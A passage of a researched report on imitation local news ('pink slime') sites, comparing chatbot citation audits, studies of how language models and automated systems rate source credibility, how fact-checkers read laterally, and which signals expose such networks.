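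Google called the questions rare and unrepresentative, and argued that some "failed" answers still contained useful context and links. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better answer. Tests that record only the first reply may therefore understate the quality of the answers a careful user can get.

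### NewsGuard's interest in the results

NewsGuard chooses the false claims for its audits, decides which sites count as partisan and sells products that address the problems it reports. Its $4.95-a-month browser extension shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and NewsGuard also licenses data to AI companies. *Microsoft's Copilot* (NewsGuard, 2024) advertises a partnership that lets Copilot use NewsGuard's reliability ratings and catalogue of false claims.

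NewsGuard therefore benefits when chatbots look unreliable, although the comparatively good results of its test with NPR suggest that its findings are not always alarming. That result is also more independent than NewsGuard's own audits, because NPR journalists judged the answers, though NewsGuard supplied the claims and fact-checks.

Microsoft's access to the ratings did not keep such sites out of Copilot's answers. In 2025, after the partnership began, Copilot produced nearly all the Pravda citations that Alyukov and colleagues found, and in the 2026 midterm audit it cited partisan local sites in 54.2 per cent of its answers. Microsoft may have used the ratings only in certain cases or stopped using them.

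### Comparing the results

The table separates outcomes that the headline figures tend to combine. A dash means the accounts described above give no rate for that outcome.

| Test | Source of the claims or sites | Cited the source | Repeated or supported the claim | Debunked or rejected it | Identified the source as partisan or propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi, 2024 | Dougan's network | – | 32%, including cautious answers | 43% | – |
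| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Pravda network | – | 33% | – | – |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Pravda network | 8% | 5% | – | 1 of 34 citing answers |
| Demos, July 2026 | Prigozhin's foundation | – | 16.6% | 52% | – |
| NPR, July 2026 | Russian, Chinese and Iranian narratives | – | About a quarter failed or were muddled | About 75% | – |
| NewsGuard, September 2026 | Partisan local sites | 48.2% | Not measured | Not measured | 1 of 168 answers |

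NewsGuard's first two audits allow a rough comparison between a network with plenty of filler and one with very little. Chatbots repeated false claims from Dougan's network, which publishes a lot of rewritten news, 32 per cent of the time, and false claims from Pravda, which has little filler, 33 per cent of the time. These rates give no sign that filler helps false claims get into answers, but they are weak evidence that it makes no difference, because the audits were nine months apart and used different claims. Pravda's greater volume could also have made up for its lack of filler, and much of Dougan's filler was slanted rather than neutral.

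## How well do models judge such a site when asked?

The evidence so far suggests that models do not judge such sites very well. They usually recognise notorious misinformation sites, but an obscure site with a bland name and mostly accurate pages gives them little to judge by. In a student project at Berkeley, ChatGPT gave pink slime sites an average of about 7 out of 10 for trustworthiness. Other studies have mostly tested better-known outlets, and few have used recent models.

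### Judging by the name

The simplest test is to give a model a site's address and ask for a rating. Yang and Menczer (2025) did this with nine models in *Accuracy and political bias of news source credibility ratings by large language models* and compared the answers with expert ratings collected by Lin and colleagues. Eldifrawi and colleagues report that the models' ratings correlated at about 0.50 with the experts' and 0.79 with one another's, where 1 would mean an identical ranking.

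A correlation of 0.50 with the experts is only moderate, but some of the expert ratings that Lin and colleagues compared agreed with one another less. The correlation of 0.79 between models is more worrying, because it suggests that models share many of their mistakes and that a second model is a poor check on the first. If every model correlated at 0.50 with the experts and 0.79 with every other model, averaging all nine would raise the correlation with the experts only to about 0.55. If their mistakes were independent, it would rise to about 0.87.

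Larger models often declined to rate lesser-known sites because they lacked information, while smaller models made more errors. Declining would be the right response to the invented site, since a model can't learn about the 20 false articles from the site's name.

Some models invent a reputation for a site. Eldifrawi and colleagues asked two models about gooddaytemple.com, which Media Bias/Fact Check rates as low in credibility. Google's Gemma 3 rated it medium and made up a Californian charity with published accounts and a good score from a charity evaluator. Meta's Llama 3.3 rated the site low, but only because it had no information about it. Llama also rated the Witney Gazette medium because the name suggested local news, although Media Bias/Fact Check rates it high.

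In the most recent test of this kind, Eldifrawi and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to sort 60 sites into low, medium and high credibility from its own knowledge. Half the sites were new, and the researchers had chosen recent articles from the other half. The model's ratings matched those of Media Bias/Fact Check for 55.7 per cent of the sites, compared with about 33 per cent expected from random guessing.

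### Judging by the homepage

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the homepage text of news sites, which contains more evidence than a site's name. NewsGuard had rated 1,188 of the 2,286 English-language sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable. The researchers asked each model to call each site reliable or unreliable, without defining either word, and to list keywords that explained its choice. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported similar results for 2,302 sites and three models from 2024.

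The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 per cent of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones, and Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 35 and 32 per cent of them. On the 916 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had also rated, the models were often more than 90 per cent accurate for those with high or low credibility, but they disagreed about the medium-credibility sites. Llama 4 Maverick classified 77 per cent of these as unreliable and GPT-4o mini 75 per cent, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them almost evenly between reliable and unreliable.

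These models were too suspicious more often than they were too trusting. If they treated a mixed-content site as they treated the middle group, many of them would reject it, but they would also reject plenty of honest newspapers.

The keywords suggest that the models may not be so strict with an imitation local newspaper. One list contained the homepage words that the model identified as deciding its rating. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick often listed "local news" for reliable sites. Common entries for unreliable sites included "trump", "biden" and "deep state".

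Operators can cheaply produce filler that makes a site look like a local news source. In 2020, NewsGuard's *Metric Media Network* described how the network's automated articles gave the sites "a local feel" and let them pass as neutral sources of local news. A model that counts local news in a site's favour would rate such a site higher because of the articles its operator uses to disguise it.

The strength of the cue's effect on ratings of such a site is unknown. Loru and colleagues included only outlets with a national or international focus, so they tested no local newspapers, real or imitation. The keywords are also the models' own explanations, and a model can list a word that had no effect on its rating. Metric Media's front pages would also give models mixed cues, because they carry far more politics than the sites' archives.

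The models may not have relied much on the homepages. When Loru and colleagues gave them only the sites' addresses, Gemini's F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. The F1 score combines how many sites of a given kind a model finds with how often it is right when it labels a site as that kind. The researchers suspect that the models relied mostly on what they had learned about each outlet in training. A model would have no such information about a new or obscure site, so its average score on established outlets probably overstates how well it would judge one.

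Politics affected the ratings too. Among sites that NewsGuard considers reliable, every model wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues think this happens because the training data links right-wing vocabulary with misinformation, and they do not infer that the models have partisan preferences. Whatever the cause, a low rating for a conservative network such as Metric Media might reflect its politics rather than its hidden backing. A Democratic-leaning imitation newspaper with the same amount of filler might get a better rating.

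### Asking an agent to investigate

A model with tools could look beyond the homepage. In the earlier version of their research, Loru and colleagues built agents from Gemini and GPT models and asked them to assess 71 news sites. The agents could open pages, search the web and ask another model to analyse text. They assessed transparency more often than any other criterion, but Gemini searched the web for only 23 per cent of the sites and GPT for 20 per cent.

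The instructions partly explain these low rates, because they described web search as a fallback and barred the agents from looking up human ratings or using anything they already knew about the outlet. An agent with more freedom might have searched more. Still, an agent that assesses transparency without leaving the site can only check what the operator chose to disclose.

The later version had the same limitation. Its agents, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, usually ranked ownership transparency among the three most important of six criteria, but they could read only the homepage and up to two articles. Two random articles from the invented site would both be accurate 96 per cent of the time. In a sample of 27 Italian outlets, the agents correctly identified every unreliable site but had trouble with the reliable ones.

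A site's own disclosures can be misleading, as Metric Media's sites show. Many of them have an "About us" page that names the company and a nonprofit foundation, and an agent might give them credit for that. NewsGuard failed the sites on ownership because they did not name the foundation's donors or disclose the chief executive's paid political work. NewsGuard found that work in election spending records and on the website of another of his companies.

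### Seven out of ten

The Berkeley project is the most direct test. Grotenstein and Forman asked ChatGPT about more than 1,900 websites, including both pink slime sites and genuine local news, for their 2024–25 student report, *Pink Slime*. ChatGPT was "broadly more skeptical" of the pink slime sites but still gave them an average of 7 out of 10 for trustworthiness.

Professional raters are much harsher. NewsGuard scores North Boston News below 40 out of 100. Media Bias/Fact Check rates Metric Media as low in credibility because it lacks transparency, publishes false information and runs more than 1,000 imitation local sites. Both accept that most of the automated stories are accurate, but they marked the network down for the small remainder and for what it conceals.

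The score of 7 is hard to interpret because Grotenstein and Forman do not report the average for genuine newspapers. If genuine papers averaged 9, ChatGPT could separate the two groups fairly well. If they averaged 7.3, it might be giving much the same score to anything that looks like a newspaper. The two-page report also omits the prompt, the version of ChatGPT and whether it could open the sites. Grotenstein and Forman call their underlying paper "rudimentary" and planned to continue the work.

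Even a clear difference between the averages would not help someone who asks about a single site, because they would see only the score of 7, which sounds like an endorsement.

### Judging by a sample of articles

Eldifrawi and colleagues describe two automated ways to rate a site that Mujahid and colleagues (2025) tried. One was the majority vote on five of the site's articles, which the invented site would almost always pass. In the other, GPT-3.5 answered 18 questions about the outlet, based on Media Bias/Fact Check's criteria, and a simpler program turned the answers into a rating. The second method worked better but depended heavily on what the model already knew. When Eldifrawi and colleagues adapted it to their own data, most of its errors were on newly launched sites.

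Their own system, DCEF (Domain Credibility Evaluation Framework), avoids this problem by never seeing the site's name. The researchers collected 25,141 articles from 300 sites, of which Media Bias/Fact Check rated 100 as low, 100 as medium and 100 as high in credibility. DCEF uses Llama 3.3 to label each article in four ways:

- factual, mixed or misleading, after a comparison with Google search results;
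- politically biased or neutral;
- propaganda or not;
- honest or deceptive in its headline.

Recent articles count for more. If a site's newest article dates from year *L*, an article from year *y* has the weight

*w* = 1/(*L* − *y* + 1).

An article from the latest year counts fully, one from the year before counts half, and one from two years before counts a third. DCEF adds up the weights for each label and converts each sum to a share of the total. A *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no tests on such numbers, then gives the site one of the three ratings.

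DCEF agreed with Media Bias/Fact Check on 88.4 per cent of the sites, compared with 83.4 per cent without the time weights. GPT-5.5 agreed on 58.9 per cent, using a majority vote on up to five articles per site. The comparison favours DCEF, because its decision tree was trained on other sites with Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, while GPT-5.5 received only a brief request to rate the articles. DCEF also scored 92 per cent on the 60 sites whose articles were too new for Llama 3.3 to have seen in training, so it seems to work on unfamiliar sites, unlike a rater that relies on reputation.

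### The invented site in DCEF

Nobody has run DCEF on a site like the invented one, so the following is an inference from DCEF's formula and published results. Suppose Llama 3.3 correctly labels all 1,000 articles, 980 as factual and 20 as misleading. The misleading share then depends only on when the site published the articles.

| When the articles appeared | Misleading share after weighting |
|---|---|
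| All 1,000 in the same year | 2.0% |
| Filler spread evenly over five years, false articles all in the latest year | 4.3% |
| Filler spread evenly over five years, false articles all two years before the latest | 1.5% |

Time weighting makes a recent campaign count for more, but it also helps an operator who returns to covering petrol prices after the election. Even a 4.3 per cent share would probably not lower the rating. In a separate test of factual accuracy alone, DCEF's sample from CBS Sports had 16 factual articles, one mixed and one misleading. After weighting, the misleading share was about 5 per cent, and the site still got a "high" rating for factual reporting, the same as its rating from Media Bias/Fact Check.

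The other labels would do little to change this. The share of factual articles and the share free of propaganda together account for 86 per cent of the decision tree's "importance", a measure of how much each number contributes to the tree's sorting. If all 1,000 articles came from the same year and Llama 3.3 marked all 20 false ones as propaganda, 98 per cent would still count as free of it. DCEF would most likely rate the site high.

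An honest sports site deserves a high rating. The invented site would also get one, because DCEF, like any pooled estimate, does not account for which subject the errors are about.

DCEF might also fail to recognise the false articles. Llama 3.3 scored well (an F1 of 0.91) on claims checked by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, but those claims have usually attracted wide coverage. A Google search about Whitlock, the council candidate, might return only the invented site's own pages. DCEF would then use those pages as evidence and count an article that agrees with them as factual.

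Accurate articles can also serve a hidden client. NewsGuard found that in July 2020 a political committee paid $7,000 to a company run by Metric Media's chief executive for work opposing one candidate and supporting the other in a congressional primary runoff in Georgia. Around the same time, Metric Media's Georgia sites published five stories that favoured the second candidate or criticised the first. None mentioned the payments. DCEF could correctly label all five as factual and might mark some as biased, but it would have no way to detect the payments.

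Small samples create another weakness. Eldifrawi and colleagues recommend using more than eight of a site's most recent articles, because no site with eight or more produced an error in their main test. An operator could push the false articles out of such a small sample by publishing a batch of petrol stories. The dataset contained only one article from the Fox News site, which was factual and neutral, so DCEF rated the outlet high, whereas Media Bias/Fact Check rates it low.

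### Pink slime names among the errors

DCEF misjudged at least one site, upgazette.com, whose name matches that of a pink slime outlet. Nieman Lab lists the UP Gazette among the Michigan sites that the *Lansing State Journal* tied to Metric Media. DCEF also misjudged two sites with names similar to those of pink slime outlets, though their ownership is unconfirmed. The name wcalabamanews.com fits a pattern of combining compass directions with states, which Columbia Journalism Review's *As election looms, a network of mysterious ‘pink slime’ local news outlets* (2020) describes with examples such as SW Oklahoma News. The name tamparepublic.com resembles that of the Houston Republic, a Metric Media site.

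Eldifrawi and colleagues do not discuss pink slime or give the direction of each of these errors. If the UP Gazette had the same low rating as the rest of Metric Media, the error must have favoured the site, because DCEF has no lower category.

All the errors in the main test, including those for the UP Gazette and tamparepublic.com, involved sites with fewer than eight articles. The researchers attribute them to unrepresentative samples and to mistakes in labelling individual articles, especially recent, heavily weighted ones. The errors do not prove that filler misled the system, because with so few articles there was hardly any filler to average over.

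### Does a source's name change the answer?

A model's stated judgment of a source's credibility is a useful but imperfect guide to whose facts it will repeat. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open models conflicting facts from invented sources, and also asked them directly which source was more credible. They compared 15 pairs of source types in each model, or 195 cases. In 139 cases, the direct question produced a stronger preference for the source type the model favoured when choosing between facts. In 38, the preference reversed.

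Most of the models slightly preferred a newspaper from the same place as the person or building in question over one from elsewhere. If they treated real names the same way, an imitation newspaper named after Whitlock's town would have a small advantage over an honest paper from the next county. Official sources would have a larger advantage, since most of the models ranked government agencies above newspapers. Council minutes could therefore outweigh a false story if they addressed the same claim and the search found them.

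The researchers also let the models answer that the question could not be settled, which was often the most sensible choice. Some models, such as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, used this option freely, giving it an average probability of 59 per cent when the facts had no sources and 46 per cent when they did. The OLMo 2 model of the same size gave it 0.2 per cent in both cases.

Schuster and colleagues developed extra training that reduced the effect of repeated claims by up to 79.2 per cent while keeping at least 72.5 per cent of the models' original source preferences. This could help against a network that prints the same story on hundreds of sites, but it would not help against a single convincing imitation newspaper, because a model that still prefers newspapers would also prefer fake ones.

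Well-known names have a much stronger effect. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, showed models that can read images screenshots of six neutral news articles, changing only the newspaper's name at the top, and asked whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source". In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No" ranged from +6.32 for the New York Times to −4.59 for the National Enquirer. If those were the only two possible answers, the probability of "Yes" would be 99.8 per cent for the Times and 1 per cent for the Enquirer.

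The ranking of outlets largely matched Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, with a correlation of 0.88, although eight outlets are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. Mistakes included a favourable score for the Daily Mail, which Media Bias/Fact Check rates low. Across seven models, larger ones tended to give a wider range of scores.

Liao and Cao also varied the article, using a well-sourced version and one with warning signs. The model still gave a trusted name a favourable score with the weaker version, and the name had about 1.8 times as much influence as the content. They interpret this as a failure to weigh the evidence, but the question was about the source, and one poor article is little reason to change an opinion of the New York Times. The result would be more troubling if the model had scored the weaker version just as favourably when asked whether the article itself was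 true.

An unknown local site has no such reputation to exploit. In tests of several cues across seven models, an outlet's name, logo or web address could outweigh the content, but the page layout, a named author and authorities quoted in the text could not, although a broadsheet design seemed more credible than a tabloid one. A professional template may therefore help an imitation newspaper less with these models than its operator hopes. However, if a model associates the name Houston Post with the original newspaper, it might place some trust in the Russian-linked site that took the name. Liao and Cao tested only famous outlets that still exist, so this is a guess.

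Telling a model to disregard a source's name may not stop it from favoring that source. According to Liao and Cao, Khan and colleagues found in twelve language models that preferences for particular sources could outweigh content and persist despite explicit instructions to ignore them.

GPT-5.5, the newest model in any of these tests, is no longer among the leading models. The more recent chatbots in NewsGuard's September 2026 audit almost never identified the partisan sites they cited as partisan, but NewsGuard did not ask them to rate those sites. Some might have recognised the sites if asked, but most people who get a plausible answer about a local election have no particular reason to ask.

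## How do people and fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar site?

Most people judge an unfamiliar site by looking at it, while professional fact-checkers quickly leave it to find out who runs it. The fact-checkers do much better, but their method works only if somebody has already written about the site. A model with a search tool could do the same, but no published test appears to have measured how well models rate a site when they can search freely for information about it.

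### Four kinds of credibility

In a 1999 paper listed by the Stanford Web Credibility Project, Fogg and Tseng distinguished four kinds of credibility: presumed, reputed, surface and experienced. In his book *Persuasive Technology*, Fogg applies them to websites and calls experienced credibility "earned". The final column of this table is an interpretation.

| Kind | What it rests on | The book's example | How a mixed-content site could imitate it |
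|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed | General assumptions | An address ending in .org | A name like North Boston News |
| Reputed | Endorsements and reports by others | An award from a computer magazine | Praise from sister sites, or a defunct newspaper's name |
| Surface | First impressions | A professional design | A newspaper template |
| Experienced | First-hand use over time | A year of consistently accurate information | A year of accurate petrol prices |

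Presumed credibility can be easy to gain. In Stanford surveys, people said a site was more believable if it represented a nonprofit organisation. The average effect was +1.2 in 1999 and +0.7 in 2002, on a scale from −3 to +3. Many of Metric Media's sites name a nonprofit foundation on their "About us" pages.

Schuster and colleagues used the same scheme to design their tests of language models. To vary reputed credibility, they gave invented newspapers different circulation figures. All 13 models tended to favour the paper with the larger circulation, a figure that an operator could make up.

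### How much appearance counts

In a Stanford study published in 2003, over 2,500 people compared pairs of live websites and commented on their credibility. About 46 per cent of the comments mentioned the site's visual design. The researchers "had hoped to see that people used more rigorous evaluation strategies" (quoted in Bailey, 2014, *Web credibility*).

The features people mention when judging a site are not always the ones that influence them. Design may have been a better clue in the past, when a polished site suggested that its owner had money and staff. An operator can now buy a newspaper template for a few dollars.

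Fogg proposes in *Prominence-Interpretation Theory* that people first notice something on a site and then interpret it. This may help explain why hidden ownership does so little damage to a site's credibility. Readers won't notice that the owner's name is missing unless they are already looking for it.

### Can readers tell the difference?

Kevin DeLuca, a political scientist at Yale, led an experiment in which people viewed traditional news sites and algorithmically generated ones. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Pink slime alert*, 46 per cent preferred the generated site. Other participants first received a tip sheet on checking bylines and finding information about a site. They used its advice, but 41 per cent still preferred the generated site.

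If each person chose between one real newspaper's site and one generated site, random choices would give 50 per cent, so readers barely favoured the real newspapers. Tech & Learning's *AI-Generated Pink Slime Is On The Rise. Here’s How To Avoid It* says people were asked which site they would rather get their news from, so their answers don't show whether they mistook the generated site for a newspaper. Some may have recognised it and liked it anyway, perhaps because it had no intrusive advertisements. The result therefore doesn't support the claim in Gallagher's *What is Pink Slime?* (2026) that people often trust these sites more than real ones.

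Darr (2023), in *Assessing the Credibility of Deceptive Local Media*, showed people the same headline from a fake local newspaper, a fake local website or a real television station, and measured how credible they found the source. People found the fake website as credible as the real station, but the fake newspaper less credible than either.

In a six-day Tow Center study described in Columbia Journalism Review, 90 people from 35 states and Washington, DC responded to partisan local sites. The center reported that many had positive first impressions but mixed views on whether the sites were trustworthy.

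### Who visits these sites?

Moore, Dahlke and colleagues, in *The Consumption of Pink Slime Journalism*, used records of American adults' web browsing in the months around the 2020 election. Early results, reported in Local News Initiative's *As ‘pink slime’ aims to fill local news vacuum, is anyone reading?* (2023), show that only 3.7 per cent of people visited a pink slime site, compared with 36.4 per cent for local news sites and 39.1 per cent for known misinformation sites. The heaviest reader of pink slime opened ten articles. People in areas without local newspapers were no more likely than others to visit a pink slime site.

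Visitors were more likely to be under 30 and to support Joe Biden, although most of the sites promoted conservative causes. The data also covered left-leaning networks such as Courier Newsroom, which may partly explain the higher share of Biden supporters.

Stories on subjects such as petrol prices or professional licences made up well over half of what the sites published, but nobody in the data read any of them. This filler can't have given these readers a year of good experience with a site, though it may have made the front page look like a local paper's. An automated rater that samples the archive, however, would read mostly filler.

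The browsing data leave out printed editions and people who heard a story second-hand. In May 2022, Metric Media's West Cook News falsely reported that a high school near Chicago was introducing race-based grading. The story spread widely on social media and among national conservative outlets, despite the school's denials.

Small sites can now also reach people who never visit them, through chatbots. *Where Truth Lies* (Chua, 2026) describes how an obscure election site run by one person became a key source for chatbots, which repeated some of its errors. The person who ran it had no malicious intent, and the site just happened to suit language models. ChatGPT's citations of it fell sharply after the Washington Post raised the matter. Huo reported that, before the midterms, ChatGPT also drew on the sites of unknown origin that were promoting Democratic House candidates, while Google's products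 avoided promoting them.

### What fact-checkers do differently

*Lateral reading* means judging a site by leaving it and looking it up in other sources. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people evaluate live websites while thinking aloud. Ten were historians with doctorates, ten were professional fact-checkers and 25 were first-year students at Stanford.

One task compared articles about bullying from two American medical organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which split from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, has an estimated 200 to 500. The College's site has an official-looking logo, and its article was written by a doctor and had an abstract and references.

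All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Five of the historians could not decide between the two, and 60 per cent of the students chose the College. One student praised the College's layout and said the lack of advertisements made it seem "much more legitimate".

The fact-checkers left the College's page after an average of 32 seconds. One of them spent eight seconds there before searching for the organisation's name and reading about the split on Wikipedia. When he returned to the article, he recognised that its advice that schools should not single out any group was a way to avoid addressing the bullying of gay pupils. He said he would never have known this from the article alone.

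Seven of the ten historians commented on the article's references, and several said the references made them trust the article more. Six of the ten references were to refereed journals. Like accurate filler, they were genuine but gave no information about the organisation's motives.

Another task used an article on minimumwage.com, which argued that raising American wages to Danish levels would raise food prices and eliminate jobs. The site said it was a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a "nonprofit research organization". Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, had created both the site and the institute. The main deception was about who was behind the site, so checking the article's facts would not have exposed it.

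Participants had five minutes. Those who had not reached the institute's site by then got up to three more minutes and a hint that another organisation was paying for the site.

| Group | Average score out of 4, before any hint | Average time to find the institute | Share who found the firm | Average time to find the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 3.3 | 51 seconds | 100% | 3 min 25 s |
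| Historians | 1.3 | 3 min 40 s | 60% | 6 min |
| Students | 0.5 | 5 min 18 s | 40% | 6 min 59 s |

One fact-checker spent six seconds on the article and then opened the "About" page, which gave her the institute's name. She called the institute's description of itself "profoundly not helpful" and searched for the name instead. She skipped the first four results and opened an entry on SourceWatch, a site that tracks front groups. It led to a radio story about a New York Times reporter who had visited the institute's address and seen no sign of an institute there. All this took her a little over two minutes.

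Guides to spotting pink slime, including Tech & Learning's, often send readers to the "About us" page. Several of the fact-checkers went there too, but to find a name to search for, and they did not accept the site's description of itself.

Each professional group had only ten people, so the exact times mean little, but the differences are large. The fact-checkers also got full marks for their assessment of the Academy, so they were not just suspicious of everything. By contrast, some of the models that Loru and colleagues tested wrongly rejected many reliable sites.

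### Can people learn it?

School pupils can learn to judge online material better, at least to some extent. In 2022 Wineburg, McGrew and colleagues published a study of 499 high school students in one American city. The 271 students who had six 50-minute lessons in methods such as lateral reading improved significantly more at this than the 228 in ordinary classes. The researchers matched the two groups instead of assigning students at random, so other differences between the classes could account for part of the gain.

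The lessons involved much more practice than DeLuca's tip sheet. They also aimed to improve judgment, whereas DeLuca measured preference. The two results don't conflict, because a person can learn to identify a partisan site and still enjoy reading it.

Readers who leave a site to check it also need to search well. Stanford News (2017) notes that even the historians and students who left the site often searched badly, for example by omitting the quotation marks that make a search engine look for an exact phrase. Poynter recommends lateral reading as a first step against pink slime, but a reader who searches for a generic name like "North Boston News" without quotation marks may get mostly news about Boston.

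### Can a model with search do the same?

A current model with a search tool seems able to do everything the fact-checkers did. On minimumwage.com, they visited an average of six sites before reaching a conclusion, which a model could do in much less time. It is less clear whether a model would investigate a site when the user has only asked about a candidate.

Existing tests provide little evidence on whether AI systems investigate unfamiliar sites as fact-checkers do. Loru and colleagues did not let their agents look up human ratings of a site, which a fact-checker would do early on. The chatbots in NewsGuard's midterm audit could search freely but almost never identified a cited site as partisan. They may not have investigated the sites, or may have done so without telling the user.

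In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested the simpler remedy of telling a model what kind of sources to prefer. They studied a public information service before Iceland's referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. Google's Gemini models searched the web and answered 287 questions, with instructions to favour authoritative sources and avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites.

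Five experts reviewed 187 of these answers and objected to at least one source in 65 (35 per cent), almost always because they considered it untrustworthy or irrelevant. None of the 287 answers cited Iceland's public broadcaster, the country's most widely used news source. In a separate test, listing trusted domains in the instructions raised their share of citations only from 12 to 21 per cent. Well-written, relevant answers were no more likely than others to have trustworthy sources.

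An instruction to find out who runs each site might work better, because it specifies an action, not just a preference. But if an answer cites five sites and each check takes six pages, the model has to read 30 extra pages. A company could check each site once and store the result, but that would be a domain-level rating, and the company would have to update it whenever a site changed hands.

### When nobody has written about the site

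Reporters had already investigated both misleading organisations in Wineburg and McGrew's tasks. The fact-checker needed only two minutes to assess the institute because a reporter had visited it.

The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) shows how difficult the first investigation of a site can be. On Facebook, the California Courier describes its mission as transparency, but its website gives no information about its ownership. The Markup tried to reach its writers and the Lincoln Club, a political group associated with similar sites elsewhere, by email, phone and social media, but nobody answered. A reader who looks up the Courier can now find The Markup's article, but reporters may never investigate a site that covers one town council.

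A search for the invented site might return little except its own pages. One of the historians had this problem when she searched for "minimum wage.com" and got a full page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She added the word "conservative", got another unhelpful page and went back to reading the site.

Finding no outside coverage of a site is only weak evidence against it. Suppose outside sources have written about 60 per cent of honest small news sites but only 20 per cent of fronts, and that an unfamiliar site is equally likely to be either. A search that finds nothing would then lower the probability that the site is honest from 50 to 33 per cent. That would justify a warning that the source is unknown, but not an accusation that it is a front.

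Lateral reading can mislead people when a site has borrowed another publication's name. Someone who looks up the Houston Post will find independent evidence about the original newspaper, not about the site that took its name.

### When sister sites vouch for it

Network operators can also supply the outside sources themselves. One warning sign in Carnegie Mellon University's *Signs of Pink Slime News* is that a site highlights other "local news sites" belonging to the same operator. A reader who leaves the invented site and finds the story about Whitlock, the council candidate, on three of the operator's other sites may think several newsrooms have confirmed it.

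A model that counts agreeing sources would make the same mistake. In the voting method from *Knowledge-Based Trust*, an ordinary site with an accuracy of 0.8 multiplies the support for its answer by 40. Three such sites multiply the support by 64,000 if they are independent, but if one operator wrote the story for all three, they should count as one source and multiply it by only 40. Somebody has to check whether the sites share an owner before a person or a model treats their agreement as confirmation.

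## Which signals are hardest for such a site to fake?

The hardest signals for a large network to hide are the text, servers and staff its sites share, because it could not afford to run a thousand sites without sharing them. A single site, like the invented one, has no sister sites to link it to. For such a site, the best check is whether a source outside the operator's control supports the claim, though such a source may not exist. Wording is the easiest signal to fake. A useful signal must also avoid flagging small genuine newspapers, which often have as few links, readers and fact-checks as an imitation does.

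### Wording

Shahriar, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism*, compared 40,000 randomly chosen pink slime articles from the NELA-PS collection with articles from genuine local papers. They first removed near-duplicates, such as two petrol stories that differed only in the town and the price, which cut the pink slime sample by 76 per cent and the local news sample by 10 per cent. The pink slime articles averaged about 9 sentences, against 23 for local news, and had a smaller vocabulary.

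The researchers then ran three fake-news detectors on the pink slime articles. Sixty per cent of the articles triggered none of the detectors, and only 7 per cent triggered all three. This suggests that a filter for fake news would miss most pink slime. It doesn't show that 60 per cent of the articles were true, because the detectors classify articles by their wording and the researchers did no fact-checking.

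A classifier trained to separate pink slime from local news did much better, with an F1 score of 89 out of 100. The researchers put articles with similar templates in the same set, either training or test, so the classifier could not succeed just by memorising templates. But the score fell to about 48 in the worst case when language models had rewritten the pink slime articles. Roughly half the test articles were pink slime, so random guessing would score about 50.

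Retraining the classifier on rewritten articles brought the score back up to 74 or 75, and lowered it by only 1 to 3 points on the original articles. The score might fall again whenever operators switched to a model with a different style, which would take CopyCop and others that already use AI rewriting almost no effort.

The classifier would also wrongly flag articles in genuine newspapers. Even before any rewriting, it got about one article in nine wrong. If it made mistakes equally often on both kinds of article, it would flag over 100 of every 1,000 articles in an honest paper, probably including short notices about road closures. It also mainly detects filler, so a planted story about Whitlock, the council candidate, might look more like real local news than a petrol story does.

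### Copied stories

Repeated text is better evidence about a network of sites than about any single article. Horne and Gruppi compared near-identical texts and found that pink slime sites copied one another heavily, even across officially separate networks. Genuine local papers seldom copied one another, although many carried the same Associated Press stories.

*Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric, 2025) applied a similar idea to 29 million articles from 4,076 news sites. The system split each article into passages of up to 100 words and grouped passages with similar meanings into about 146,000 stories. It recorded when each site published each story. An algorithm then found the pattern of copying between sites that would best explain those dates.

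The researchers ran the algorithm on 40,325 stories, mostly from sites of low or mixed reliability, and grouped the sites that seemed to copy one another. One group contained 338 sites with bland names such as southindynews.com and northalaskanews.com. Public registration records showed that all of them had registered their web addresses through the same company, Epik. Metric Media owned and operated them all.

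Story-tracking alone did not prove that sites had a common owner. It also produced one group of 492 local news sites, including the Idaho State Journal's, and another of 885 fairly mainstream sites. Finding sites in the same group is a reason to look up who owns them. The 4,076 sites came from existing lists, mostly Media Bias/Fact Check's, so the method revealed connections between listed sites but did not discover new sites.

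To avoid this kind of detection, an operator would have to give each site different stories, or at least publish them on different schedules, which would remove much of the saving from running a network. Rewriting the stories might not be enough, because Hanley and colleagues tried to match passages by meaning, and a rewritten story keeps most of its meaning.

### Servers, registrations and advertising accounts

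The 1,072 sites in Horne and Gruppi's collection that were still online in January 2024 shared only 16 internet addresses. Metric Media's 967 sites used five of those addresses. Such sharing is easy to detect, but small honest newspapers also rent space on servers that hold many unrelated sites. An operator could spread its sites over more servers for a modest monthly fee.

Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, tried to distinguish disinformation sites by their registrations, hosting and security certificates. These records exist before a site publishes anything, so in principle they could allow a very early warning. The researchers' live trial found disinformation sites, but Pereira and colleagues report that its precision was only about 0.05, so about 19 of every 20 sites it flagged were not disinformation sites.

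Much of this problem arises because fronts are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 news sites are fronts, and a test catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest sites, which is 999. Only about 8 per cent of its warnings would be correct.

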